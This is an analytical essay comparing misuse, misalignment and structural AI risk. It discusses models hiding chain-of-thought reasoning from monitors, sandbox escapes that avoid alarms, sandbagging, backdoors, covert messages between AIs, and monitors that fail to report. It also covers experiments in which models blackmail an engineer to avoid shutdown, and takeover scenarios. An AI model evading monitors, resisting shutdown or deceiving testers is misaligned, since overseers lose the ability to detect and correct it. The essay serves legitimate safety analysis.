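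In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei proposes different defences for autonomy risks, which are roughly what others call misalignment, and for two kinds of misuse. For autonomy risks, he proposes training AI on written principles, studying how models work internally, monitoring the models and passing transparency laws. Misuse for destruction mainly concerns small groups or individuals with biological or cyber weapons. Until now, few people who wanted to cause mass death have had the ability, and AI could change that. He proposes safeguards on models, targeted regulation and research into biological defence to prevent it. Misuse for seizing power concerns governments and other large actors, against whom he wants export controls on critical hardware and legal limits on AI surveillance.

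If risks are categorised by the defences they need, as DeepMind proposes, then Amodei's essay is a reason to treat misuse by terrorists and misuse by governments as separate categories. Training a model to refuse to discuss pathogens doesn't stop a government that trains its own models, and export controls on chips don't stop a terrorist who pays for a subscription.

Ngo used similar examples to argue against separating misuse from misalignment at all. People who think of bioweapons as a terrorist threat tend to oppose releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. But Ngo thinks armed forces have probably built most of the worst bioweapons. The states behind them will have capable AI whether or not anyone releases it, so wider release might help defenders more. Misaligned AI systems differ just as much, since one on a server in the Bahamas is a different problem from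 one that runs throughout a major military.

The source can still matter even though Ngo is right about the variety, just as a doctor still needs to know which disease a patient has when the right treatment also depends on the patient's age.

### Ngo's pairs of problems

Ngo's more direct technical argument is that anyone who tries really hard to prevent misuse will end up doing much of the work needed to prevent misalignment, because misuse problems have counterparts in misalignment. Besides the two kinds of monitoring, he compares detecting backdoors with detecting deceptive AI, and preventing jailbreaks with preventing AI systems from passing each other covert messages.

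One difference between the defences is whether they can rely on the model's cooperation. A well-behaved model can help its developer prevent misuse by refusing a terrorist's request, but a misaligned model has no reason to help its developer catch it and may have good reason to interfere.

Monitoring for misuse and monitoring for misalignment use many of the same tools. A company that screens its users already has logs, classifiers and reviewers, and can apply them to its AI agents too. If a user asks a well-behaved model to help with a crime, the model won't try to hide the request from the monitor. But a misaligned model may try to hide its own misbehaviour, and it produces much of the evidence that the monitor would use to detect it.

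This matters most for the chain of thought, the text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers. Monitors check this text for signs of a harmful plan. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little ability to control what they wrote there. OpenAI welcomed this result because a model that can't control its visible reasoning will find it hard to keep a harmful plan out of it.

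By November the outlook for monitoring models' written reasoning was worse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two abilities that could undermine monitoring: solving problems without writing out the reasoning, and controlling what the written reasoning contains. Better basic training on text improved models' ability to reason without writing. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and training on text produced by other models could both increase their control over what they write. OpenAI regards these abilities as imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning.

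AISI has found the same trend in its tests of new models before their release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of AISI's figures. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had solved problems that would take such a student about six minutes. Recent models were also better at omitting things from their reasoning when testers told them to, though they still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words.

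In another of AISI's experiments, testers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a model can do. The monitor could see the model's actions but not its reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused to try. The tested version had its safeguards switched off, so these refusals show how much a developer can gain from a model's own reluctance, though a developer who fears misalignment can't count on it.

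The experiments measured what models can do on request, and AISI gives no figures for how often models leave things out of their reasoning in ordinary use. The results also don't clearly support separate defences, because the models were told to hide things. An agent that hides something on a tester's instructions is behaving like an agent obeying a criminal, and a monitor that misses one would probably miss the other. Ngo could fairly say that the decline of visible reasoning weakens monitoring for both misuse and misalignment.

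The cooperation test therefore divides cases slightly differently from DeepMind's definitions, because some misuse is technically more like misalignment than like other misuse. A model with working safeguards helps the developer stop a terrorist who asks it for assistance. But if the terrorist has stolen the model and trained away its refusals, it is no more helpful to the developer than a misaligned model would be.

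Ngo's comparison works best for backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model, which then acts normally until it meets a trigger such as a code word. A deceptive AI might also act normally until something in its situation changes. In both cases, some input makes the model behave radically differently, and developers can't rely on the model to identify that input. Forethought's secretly loyal AI could count as either a backdoored model or a deceptive AI, depending on whether one focuses on the person who planted the loyalty or the AI that conceals it.

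Because of this similarity, researchers can practise detecting unplanned faults by deliberately planting one in a model and checking whether their methods find it. But someone has to tamper with the model or its training data to create a real backdoor, and good security might catch them. Security can't prevent a harmful aim from emerging in training when nobody has tampered with anything. A deceptive model might also decide when to act based on whether anyone is watching, whereas a backdoor triggered by a simple code word would activate either way. AISI found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether a monitor is present.

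The comparison between covert messages and jailbreaks is weaker. Ngo pointed out that in both cases an AI receives an input that leads it to do something bad. If the receiving AI is well-behaved, training it to resist jailbreaks from people should also help it resist jailbreaks from another AI. But if both AIs are misaligned, the receiver cooperates willingly, so training it to resist manipulation doesn't help, and a third party has to detect the exchange.

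That third party is often another AI. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically use one leading AI agent to check the actions and reasoning of another. Shah and colleagues warn that the monitor might itself be misaligned and choose not to report what it sees. This is less likely when the monitor is watching for criminal users, because a misaligned AI has no obvious reason to protect someone misusing a different system unless it would gain from the crime.

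### Tests that need the model to try

DeepMind's misuse plan starts with capability tests, which also need some cooperation from the model, since they show what it can do only if it does its best. AISI has found that models can sometimes deliberately underperform when prompted to. There was no evidence that they did so spontaneously at the time of AISI's December 2025 report, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). Testers can counter underperformance, for instance by retraining the model on the task to draw out its full ability. Shah and colleagues recommend such methods partly to check that nobody has adjusted a model to fail. It is harder to be sure that they would work on a model that was trying to fail and was cleverer than its testers.

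Misuse and misalignment also differ in what a developer can safely do after a bad test result. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, consider it sensible to fix a narrow fault, such as a specific jailbreak, by training the model to resist it. For misalignment, their experiments suggest that training against the failed test can do more to make the test unreliable than to fix the model.

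They built on an earlier Anthropic study, *Agentic misalignment*, which placed AI models in invented situations where they could achieve their goals only by doing harm. For example, a model could blackmail an engineer who was about to shut it down. The models consistently chose to do harm rather than fail, although they preferred ethical options when they had any.

Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose basic training predated that study and so couldn't have included descriptions of the tests. In tests of whether it would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, Sonnet 4 did so 22 percent of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in very similar situations lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons,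 the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with nearly three times as much of this material it fell to about 1 percent.

However, training on situations so close to the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in a separate audit, which covered other kinds of situation. A developer who relied on this training could end up with a model that passes the original test but still misbehaves elsewhere and is harder to catch.

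A less direct method worked better. The researchers wrote conversations in which a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking rules or evading oversight, and the AI, which faced no dilemma itself, gave thoughtful advice. Training on these conversations matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better in the wider audit. In another experiment, they trained a model on fiction about admirable AI systems and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent.

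These results are evidence against a neat division between the two kinds of training. In the advice conversations, the user is the one who might do wrong, yet the training improved the AI's own conduct. Kutasov and colleagues also added descriptions of tools to existing harmlessness exercises, of the sort developers use to teach refusals. The tools didn't help with the user's request, but training on the altered exercises still substantially reduced misbehaviour in the dilemmas.

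They attribute this to earlier safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat. When a model had to use tools, it fell back on the text it was first trained on, including science fiction about badly behaved AI. If that is right, training a model to handle bad users can also shape its own aims, provided the training covers enough kinds of situation. The experiments don't show whether this would work on a model that was already deceiving its trainers. A company would also be unlikely to keep an assistant that blackmailed people in 19 percent of awkward situations.

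### When training for one harm spreads

Training a model to do one harmful thing can also make it harmful in other ways. For example, if a criminal retrains a model to write software with hidden security holes, it may start giving hostile or harmful answers to questions that have nothing to do with software. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, investigated why narrow training has such broad effects and why those effects vary so much between questions. They varied the schedule of one such training run, looking for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better in general, and found no strong example. They also found that training shifted the model's internal activity in similar ways for the narrow task and the general test questions, which suggests that the two share some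 of the same mechanisms. The activity a question produced before training helped predict how badly the model would answer it afterwards.

Emergent misalignment means that one act can create both problems. The criminal who set out to misuse a model may also have made it misaligned, perhaps even with him. The best defence against both is to keep him from retraining the model at all. That is hard when the weights are public. It is also hard when a company lets customers retrain its models, because even training data that looks harmless can remove a model's safeguards, as Shah and colleagues point out. A developer that screens customers' training data for signs of misuse is therefore also protecting itself against misalignment.

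### Which defences serve both purposes

A developer with a limited budget would like to know which defences count twice. The table gives a rough answer.

| Defence | Against a hostile user | Against a hostile model |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Useful | Little use, except against human accomplices |
| Training in refusal | Useful until someone finds a jailbreak | Can't be relied on, though it may help prevent bad aims from forming |
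| Capability tests | Useful if testers try hard enough | Useful if the model can't hide its abilities |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | Useful if it works | Useful if it works |
| Monitoring | Useful, often with the model's help | Useful, but the model may shape the evidence |
| Securing the weights | Hinders theft and retraining | Hinders escape, if the model can't defeat the security |
| Better feedback in training | Some use, by teaching better refusals | The main way to prevent bad aims |
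| Stronger defences in the outside world | Useful | Useful |

Defences outside the model may be the most dependable of those that work against both misuse and misalignment, because they don't involve the model. A DNA company that screens its orders can refuse a dangerous sequence whoever requests it. A power station that fixes its software flaws is safer from every intruder, and Shah and colleagues suggest using AI to speed up such repairs. But a very capable misaligned AI might still find weaknesses that no terrorist would.

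Removing dangerous knowledge from a model can also guard against both misuse and misalignment. A model that knows nothing about making pathogens cannot teach a terrorist to make one, or make one for its own purposes. But a capable enough model might work the knowledge out again, and removing it would also deprive honest biologists of a tool.

If a model is too weak to cause severe harm even by trying, it doesn't matter whether a human or the model itself intends the harm, and a developer can rely on the same sort of capability test for both misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues warned in 2025 that this argument might soon stop working for misalignment.

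Red teams can also test both kinds of defence. They play malicious customers to test defences against misuse, and can prompt or retrain the model to attack when testing defences against misalignment. Both tests use much of the same skill and equipment. But a company with millions of customers can assume that some of them are malicious, whereas it has to find out whether each new model is malicious. Watching a model attack on a red team's orders won't show the company whether it would attack unprompted.

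## The case that a catastrophe need not have one source

A developer who prepares separate defences against hostile users and hostile models expects an adversary. But some disasters have no adversary, or have several whose intentions explain very little of what happened. If an AI catastrophe were like that, the question of whether humans or AI systems caused it might have no good answer.

### Beyond the last step

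Zwetsloot and Dafoe made this argument in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), when most people sorted the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. "Accident" then meant harm from an AI system that behaved in unintended ways, as it had in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda. The term covered both misalignment and mistakes.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm. Investigators look for a person who misused the technology or a fault in the system, then recommend punishing the culprit or making the engineers more careful. But technology can also do damage much earlier, by changing what it makes sense for people to do. This can happen even if nobody misuses the technology and it works as designed.

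One historical example is the First World War. On one prominent account, the railway timetables of Europe's armies were so tightly interlocked that a government had to mobilise everyone quickly or nobody, so a nervous government could not take a smaller precaution. The railways worked as their designers intended and may still have helped turn a crisis into a war, though historians dispute how much they mattered.

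AI might similarly affect nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to retaliate after an attack. Suppose AI becomes so good at processing surveillance data that one state could find and destroy another's missiles and submarines. In a crisis, the second state would have a reason to fire first, before it lost its weapons, even if it only wanted to defend itself. The resulting war might not involve any AI systems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe don't claim to know how plausible this is.

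Incentives also affect how people build AI. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected her early enough to brake, though commentators had at first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that frequent stops would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit.

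Zwetsloot and Dafoe separate these cases from ordinary misuse and accidents by asking what would have happened if one person had behaved differently. Stopping a lone terrorist removes most of the danger they pose, but in many competitive situations one person's restraint leaves the risk almost unchanged. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

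Suppose, for illustration, that ten firms each have an independent 10 percent chance of letting a pathogen escape. The chance of at least one escape is then about 65 percent. If one firm eliminates its risk while the others change nothing, the figure falls only to about 61 percent. If a rule halves the risk at all ten firms, it falls to about 40 percent.

By this test, the Uber crash is a weaker example than the nuclear one. A single engineer could have left the brake on, and the pedestrian would probably have lived. The pressure on the team explains why competent people took a bad risk, but it doesn't show that nobody in particular was at fault.

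### Bob's purchase

*Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020) describes a case in which blame is much harder to assign. Bob is deciding whether to buy an AI system that plans business strategy. His firm will thrive with it and struggle without it, and many other companies face the same choice. The AI systems are profitable, but over time they also accumulate resources and influence, and their only real goal is for certain businesses to succeed in name. Bob suspects that they will control everything within several hundred years. He buys one anyway, as firms buy petrol vehicles even when their owners expect climate change to be a disaster. The AI systems eventually spend all the universe's resources on a host of thriving twenty-first-century businesses.

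Grace defines misuse as a bad outcome that the people involved wanted, misalignment as one that the AI wanted and its creators didn't, and an accident as one that happened through error and nobody in power wanted. Bob's case seems to fit all three definitions. It sounds like misuse because he knew what he was choosing and preferred it to a long, glorious human future in which his business did less well. It was misalignment because the AI's values won. And it may have been an accident that the legislators or the makers of the technology left the decision to people like Bob.

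The doubtful claim is that Bob misused the AI systems. He preferred a thriving firm and a ruined future to the alternative, but it doesn't follow that he wanted the ruin. If the AI systems broke down a century after his death and humanity recovered, his plan would still have worked perfectly, whereas a terrorist whose pathogen killed nobody would have failed. If misuse means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm, Bob didn't misuse one, because the harm was a side effect of his plan, much as a motorist's contribution to global warming is a side effect of driving.

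Bob's choice also has almost no effect, since the other companies would carry on without him. Suppose instead that his system were the only one of its kind in the world and he knew for certain that it would take everything. He still wouldn't want that result, but excusing him from misuse now looks like a technicality. Lawyers use the term "oblique intent" when someone foresees a harm without aiming at it. So knowing about the harm isn't enough for misuse when a person's share in it is tiny, but it nearly is when that person alone decides the outcome.

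Grace argues more convincingly that the disaster needed both the buyers and the AI. If the systems had shared their makers' aims, Bob's purchase would have been harmless. If all the buyers had refused, the systems would have had no businesses to run and little power. Calling either one the source would be arbitrary.

It would be easier to intervene with the developers than with the owners, though. A few developers could perhaps fix the systems or decline to sell them, but persuading millions of owners to give up money for people who will live several centuries from now is nearly hopeless without a law that binds them all.

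### Whether "accident" excuses too much

David Krueger, an AI researcher, thinks most of the existential risk from AI resembles climate change in this way. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023), he predicts that without regulation companies will deploy AI recklessly, as he would expect with any technology whose harms fall largely on other people. Calling a resulting disaster an accident would make it sound unforeseeable and excuse people who should have known better, while calling it misuse would suggest a supervillain. Krueger writes that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit.

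Several readers didn't take "accident" to mean that no one was to blame. Rohin Shah, the lead author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, replied that people call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was more likely to excuse people, since it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, pointed to the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The commission President Carter set up to investigate it had "accident" in its name and still assigned plenty of blame.

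Krueger granted that Shah had a point, but he still worried that people who hear "accident" will think developers just need to be more careful, and will overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful.

The history of the 737 MAX gives some support to both. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, recount how Boeing, under pressure from a new Airbus model, modified an old aircraft because designing a new one would have been slower and more expensive. Its engineers added software that could push the nose down. During development they gave the software more authority and let it depend on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the regulator's behalf. The sensors failed on two flights, and the pilots couldn't override the software.

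Competition explains a lot of this, but people can still reasonably blame Boeing. Barkett and colleagues use the term "normalization of deviance" for the way unsafe practices come to seem normal after repeatedly causing no disaster. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, for instance, NASA treated each flight that survived damage to its seals as evidence that the next would be safe. Barkett and colleagues think AI companies are prone to the same pattern, partly because they write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies.

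Barkett and colleagues chose three well-documented failures, so their cases can show how the drift happens but not how often it ends badly, as they acknowledge. They also overstate how innocent the drift is. They say organisations can drift towards failure without negligence or malice, but their account of Boeing sounds a good deal like negligence, since they write that its engineers knew the risks and that the company overrode their concerns under commercial pressure.

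It is hard to find a better word than "accident". One of Krueger's readers suggested "recklessness". Rob Bensinger answered that researchers who don't feel reckless at work would decide they weren't part of the problem. He thought the main trouble with "accident" was that it sounds minor, like breaking a plate.

Byrnes had a more practical reason for keeping some such distinction. He wanted to distinguish cases where an AGI kills everyone and the people who turned it on didn't want that from cases where they did. He found that newcomers tended to assume he meant deliberate killing, even after he repeatedly told them he didn't. Krueger replied that a known side effect is not an accident. He also thought that referring to "the AGI" assumes there will be only one such system, which leaves out many possible dangers.

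Byrnes agreed that accident and misuse don't cover everything, and gave the example of two countries at war, each with an AGI helping its generals to win. Both systems do what the generals want, and between them they kill everyone, though nobody wanted extinction. One could call this misuse because the generals meant to kill people, but their intentions explain only a small part of the result.

Byrnes regards such cases as exceptions, while Krueger thinks risks of this kind are the main danger. They therefore disagree largely about which route to catastrophe is most likely, and changing the terminology would not settle that. Byrnes's question is still worth asking about any particular disaster, because making AI more obedient does not protect against people who want to cause the deaths.

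### Losing control by degrees

Krueger later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a detailed account of how humanity might lose control without any war or plot. The paper starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people's interests partly because they can't run without people. Citizens also steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but these systems' dependence on people may matter more. That dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

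In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of the economy. Firms pay people to work, then make things those people want to buy. If AI does the work, most people lose their wages, and firms lose much of their reason to produce what people need. A company that insisted on close human oversight would tend to lose business to companies that didn't.

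States would change in a similar way. Governments need their citizens' taxes, and they rely on soldiers and police, who might refuse an order to shoot. Governments funded by oil revenue already depend less on their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect governments funded by taxes on AI to resemble them. As for culture, an ideology that ruins its followers has usually died out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it without any human followers.

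The obvious remedies can make people more dependent. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy food, but they depend on a state that no longer needs them. Companies enriched by AI would also lobby that state for looser rules.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that all this could happen while each AI system successfully pursues the goal it was given. There would be no misuse, because nobody set out to do harm, and no misalignment in the sense of an AI system defying its developer's intentions. They do call the economy and the state "misaligned", meaning that they no longer give people what they want. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. It concludes that much of the prevention would have to come after AI has spread, for example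 by ensuring that people can still afford to live.

People might lose their influence and stay rich, so something further would have to go wrong for them to die out. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and that suppliers might stop maintaining the infrastructure that keeps people alive. But a tiny share of a hugely productive economy could presumably feed everyone, so extinction also requires that nobody who controls that wealth uses it to do so. That is possible, but they describe it in much less detail than the loss of influence.

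Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different objection, that such accounts leave out opposition. They include many feedback loops that make things worse and none that make things better, so society slides towards disaster without serious resistance. Jedlička expects political movements and conflict, perhaps well before the most powerful AI arrives, because people act on what they think is coming.

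Kulveit and colleagues have a partial answer, since they expect automated surveillance and policing to make protest much less effective. If they are right, opponents would have a far better chance while governments still needed human police officers. A fight would also make the outcome harder to predict, but not necessarily better. Jedlička thinks the most serious disruption might come from people's reactions to AI.

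Gradual damage can also end in sudden collapse. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" risks, in which an abrupt, large-scale event destroys humanity or its prospects, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller disruptions wear down society's ability to recover until a triggering event causes a permanent collapse.

In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2035, faked videos have made it nearly impossible to know what is true, and criminals use hacked household devices to attack power grids. Mass surveillance has eroded trust in institutions, and complex AI-designed investments have made the financial system less stable. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. A society without these earlier problems might have recovered after a terrible few weeks.

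If the chain of events in Kasirzadeh's story begins with the cyberattack, its source is whoever launched the attack, but if it begins with the years of decay, thousands of people and companies contributed, most without meaning serious harm. Nothing in the story favours one starting point over the other, much as the collapse of a rusted bridge under a lorry can be traced to either the lorry or the rust.

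### Barak's "hot mess"

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, expects AI to go well. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Barak, 2026), he guesses that if it goes badly, no single event or cause will be responsible. He calls this a "hot mess" and compares it to the First World War, which no government intended to become a four-year global conflict.

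One of his scenarios begins with job losses that people blame on AI, rightly or wrongly. Public anger slows the building of data centres, computing power runs short, and AI companies save it for their richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack. The US government panics and stops the general release of new models, so only the companies and the security services can use the best AI. Rumours spread about what it can do, helped by one or two cases in which misaligned models act in the outside world without permission. China starts a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary lead, and strikes first.

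The story contains both misuse and misalignment, and neither is catastrophic by itself. The last step is a government deliberately using its advantage to attack, but classifying the whole story as misuse for that reason would leave out nearly everything that made the attack tempting.

Barak's guess is less bold than it sounds, because he defines the hot mess as a mixture of "none of the above" and "all of the above", which covers more possibilities than any single cause. His particular story is very unlikely, as he would presumably agree. If it had eight steps, each with an even chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have a one in 256 chance of happening. His guess therefore depends on there being a great many such stories, which seems plausible, though nobody has counted them.

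### A third source or a cause behind the other two

DeepMind's safety plan leaves out structural risks but contains a useful test for them. Shah and colleagues count a harm as structural if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls wouldn't have been enough to prevent it. The table applies this test to the cases above.

| Case | Last step | Would one change have prevented it? |
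|---|---|---|
| Uber crash | A test car hits a pedestrian | Probably, if an engineer had left the brake on |
| Fear of losing nuclear weapons | A government fires first | Perhaps on that day, but the fear would remain |
| Bob's purchase | AI systems take over the economy | No, unless a single system was responsible |
| War between two obedient AGIs | The fighting kills everyone | Possibly, if one side had surrendered |
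| Gradual disempowerment | There may not be one | No |
| Barak's hot mess | A government strikes first | Perhaps, though other routes to war would remain |

The Uber crash is not a structural risk in DeepMind's sense, even though competition and fear for the team's future helped cause it. In such disasters, structural causes such as incentives contribute to an ordinary human failing. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, likewise treats system failures and malicious use as the "proximate" threats and looks for the wider dynamics beyond them. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), safety engineers similarly separate accidents from hazards, which are conditions that can lead to accidents but have not yet done so. A race between firms is a hazard in this sense.

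Misalignment can have structural causes too. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) attributes misalignment partly to badly chosen objectives and partly to people's inability to see what a system is doing. Institutions influence both. A company in a hurry may train a model on whatever is easiest to measure and spend little time checking what it has learned. LaCroix adds that a system can serve one group at the expense of another. In predictive policing, for example, the communities that suffer most from biased arrest data have the least power to correct it.

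Gradual disempowerment is different, because there may be no human or AI failing for the incentives to explain. The same is true of the war between obedient AGIs, unless the war itself counts as the failing. In these cases structure does look like a third source, or at least like the only thing left that could be called a source.

In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post written with the researcher Jess Whittlestone, Clarke prefers to treat structure as a perspective one can take on any risk, including misuse and accidents, rather than as a category of risk. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, but one can ask how much incentives contribute to a particular danger. Krueger's claim that the large majority of the risk is structural would then have to mean something like "incentives matter a great deal in most of the likely routes to catastrophe",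 which is easier to defend.

Clarke still found it useful to separate two groups of cases. In one, incentives lead people to build or use AI dangerously, as happened at Uber. In the other, AI changes the incentives around an older danger, such as nuclear war. Some cases in each group involve no malice or incompetence.

Clarke had written that the Uber crash could also be described as an accident. A commenter replied that the engineers must have realised they were probably making the car less safe. Clarke largely agreed, and by then thought the categories mostly added confusion. Things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, and often through a complicated mixture of all of them, so it is rarely clear which one "mostly" caused a disaster.

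That seems the best description of most of these cases, and we can still ask practical questions about each contributing factor. Nobody at Uber wanted to kill a pedestrian, so screening the staff for malice would not have helped. Better engineers might have built a brake that didn't stop the car unnecessarily. A firm rule against any company testing with the brake off would have removed the worry about looking worse than competitors, whoever the engineers were.

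## The case that reducing one danger increases the other

Work against misalignment could make misuse worse if it makes AI obey the people who run it, because some of those people will give it terrible orders. It would then matter a good deal which of the two dangers was bigger to begin with.

### The dilemma

The worry takes the form of a dilemma about an AI powerful enough to dominate humanity:

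1. If the AI is misaligned, it may seize power for itself, since power helps with almost any goal.
2. If the AI is aligned with its operators, it does what they want, and its power is in effect theirs.
3. Some operator, now or later, will want something terrible.
4. Catastrophe therefore threatens either way.

Friederich (2023) makes the case against obedient AI in *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies*. On a common definition, an AI is aligned if it tries to do what its operators want, whether or not those operators are decent. Friederich imagines such an AI as a weapon more versatile than any in existence, or as the foundation of a dictatorship that no rival could overthrow. The dictator might even use AI-driven medicine to put off dying. A perfectly obedient AI could also end up in charge, because a ruler might leave more and more of the governing to it until it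 was too late to take it back.

The two dangers also last for different lengths of time. Friederich thinks misalignment is a danger mainly until people learn to align AI. Obedient AI stays dangerous for as long as it exists, because good operators can become corrupt or be replaced by worse ones. If the chance of catastrophic misuse were a constant 1 percent each year, a figure invented for illustration, the chance over a century would be about 63 percent.

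The yearly chance might fall. People have had nuclear weapons for eighty years, and so far deterrence seems to have helped prevent a nuclear war. Friederich doubts that it would work as well for AI, because using a nuclear weapon crosses an obvious line, while the people behind a hostile AI operation could deny responsibility. That seems right for sabotage and manipulation, but less so for an open attempt to conquer the world.

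Yum (2024), in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, makes a related argument that easier alignment could encourage misuse. Other philosophers had proposed building AI as "language agents", which have a language model at their centre and keep their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences in text files. A developer could then state a goal in English instead of as a mathematical reward, and could read the agent's plans. Yum accepts that this would make alignment easier, but objects that it would do so for everybody. An organisation that wanted AI to help it build a bioweapon might hold back for fear that the AI would make a disastrous error. If it could read the AI's thoughts, it would feel safer and might go ahead, even if that feeling of safety was mistaken.

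### Why the dilemma is not inescapable

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, take both halves of the dilemma seriously but deny that either is a logical necessity. (By AGI they mean something stronger than many people do, namely AI that is much better than humans at virtually every kind of intellectual work.)

A misaligned AI might not try to seize power, because conquering the world has downsides and a modest amount of power might serve the AI's purposes nearly as well. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that the downsides would be small for an AI far more capable than its opponents. They add that more power always helps to achieve some goals, such as maximising pleasure, which has no limit in time or space, unlike having fun tonight.

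An AI might also have no overall goal, only habits from training that different situations trigger. But those habits could include seeking power, as they do in some people, and an AGI could presumably plan. Still, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung concede that a misaligned AI with limited goals, or only habits, might pose less danger of takeover than people often assume.

The other half of the dilemma, that alignment leads to misuse, depends on the alignment target, the person or group whose goals an AI system is built to serve. If the target is a company's board, the AI gives no weight to anyone else, and the board can use it against them. But an AI whose target includes every being whose interests matter morally disregards no one. So alignment does not by definition lead to misuse, though in practice people may take control of an AI that its makers meant to serve everyone.

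Alignment also comes in degrees. An AI might be aligned enough not to take over, yet too unreliable for a tyrant to build a regime on. Conversely, alignment too weak to rule out an AI takeover might still be enough for someone to use the system for a single catastrophic task.

Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, describe another way partial success can backfire, which they call the dangerous valley. A company won't release an AI that would probably ruin the company too. Once alignment work has made the AI safe enough that the company will risk releasing it, everyone else shares the remaining risk without having agreed to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company will accept a 5 percent chance of disaster. It would keep an AI with a 50 percent chance of causing one in the laboratory, where it can do less harm, but would sell a better-aligned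 AI with a 4 percent chance.

Finally, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish static alignment, which stays fixed to the target's original wishes, from dynamic alignment, which follows those wishes as they change. For example, a president might commission an AI to run fair elections, lose one, and then tell the AI to cancel the result. A statically aligned AI would refuse because the president originally wanted fair elections, while a dynamically aligned AI would cancel the result.

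Static alignment therefore makes a long plot harder, since the plotters repeatedly need the AI to follow new orders. But if the president had noticed a mistake in the original instructions, the static AI would have kept acting on it. Static alignment thus leaves more danger of misalignment than dynamic alignment does, but less danger of misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave open which kind current training produces. Teaching a model to follow instructions seems dynamic, while teaching it a fixed set of preferences seems static.

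### Which methods would help a misuser

Since logic doesn't settle the matter, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung look at the methods developers use. They expect a tradeoff because a wholly unaligned AI would be nearly useless to a criminal, who couldn't get it to carry out a plan. Making an AI more predictable and useful to honest people also makes it more predictable and useful to criminals.

One widely used method is learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and developers train the main model to give answers that the second model rates highly. The usual aim is a model that is helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty also serve someone misusing the model, since a terrorist wants true answers to the question he asked. Harmlessness works against him, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a model with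 too little training in helpfulness or honesty would have been much less dangerous in the first place.

A model trained to be helpful, but not harmless, can assist with violence. Guest and colleagues recount how a tester posed as a radical who wanted to slow down AI progress while using an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained to be harmless. The model suggested assassinating leaders of the field and named them. OpenAI never planned to release that version, but a developer with worse intentions could stop training at the same point.

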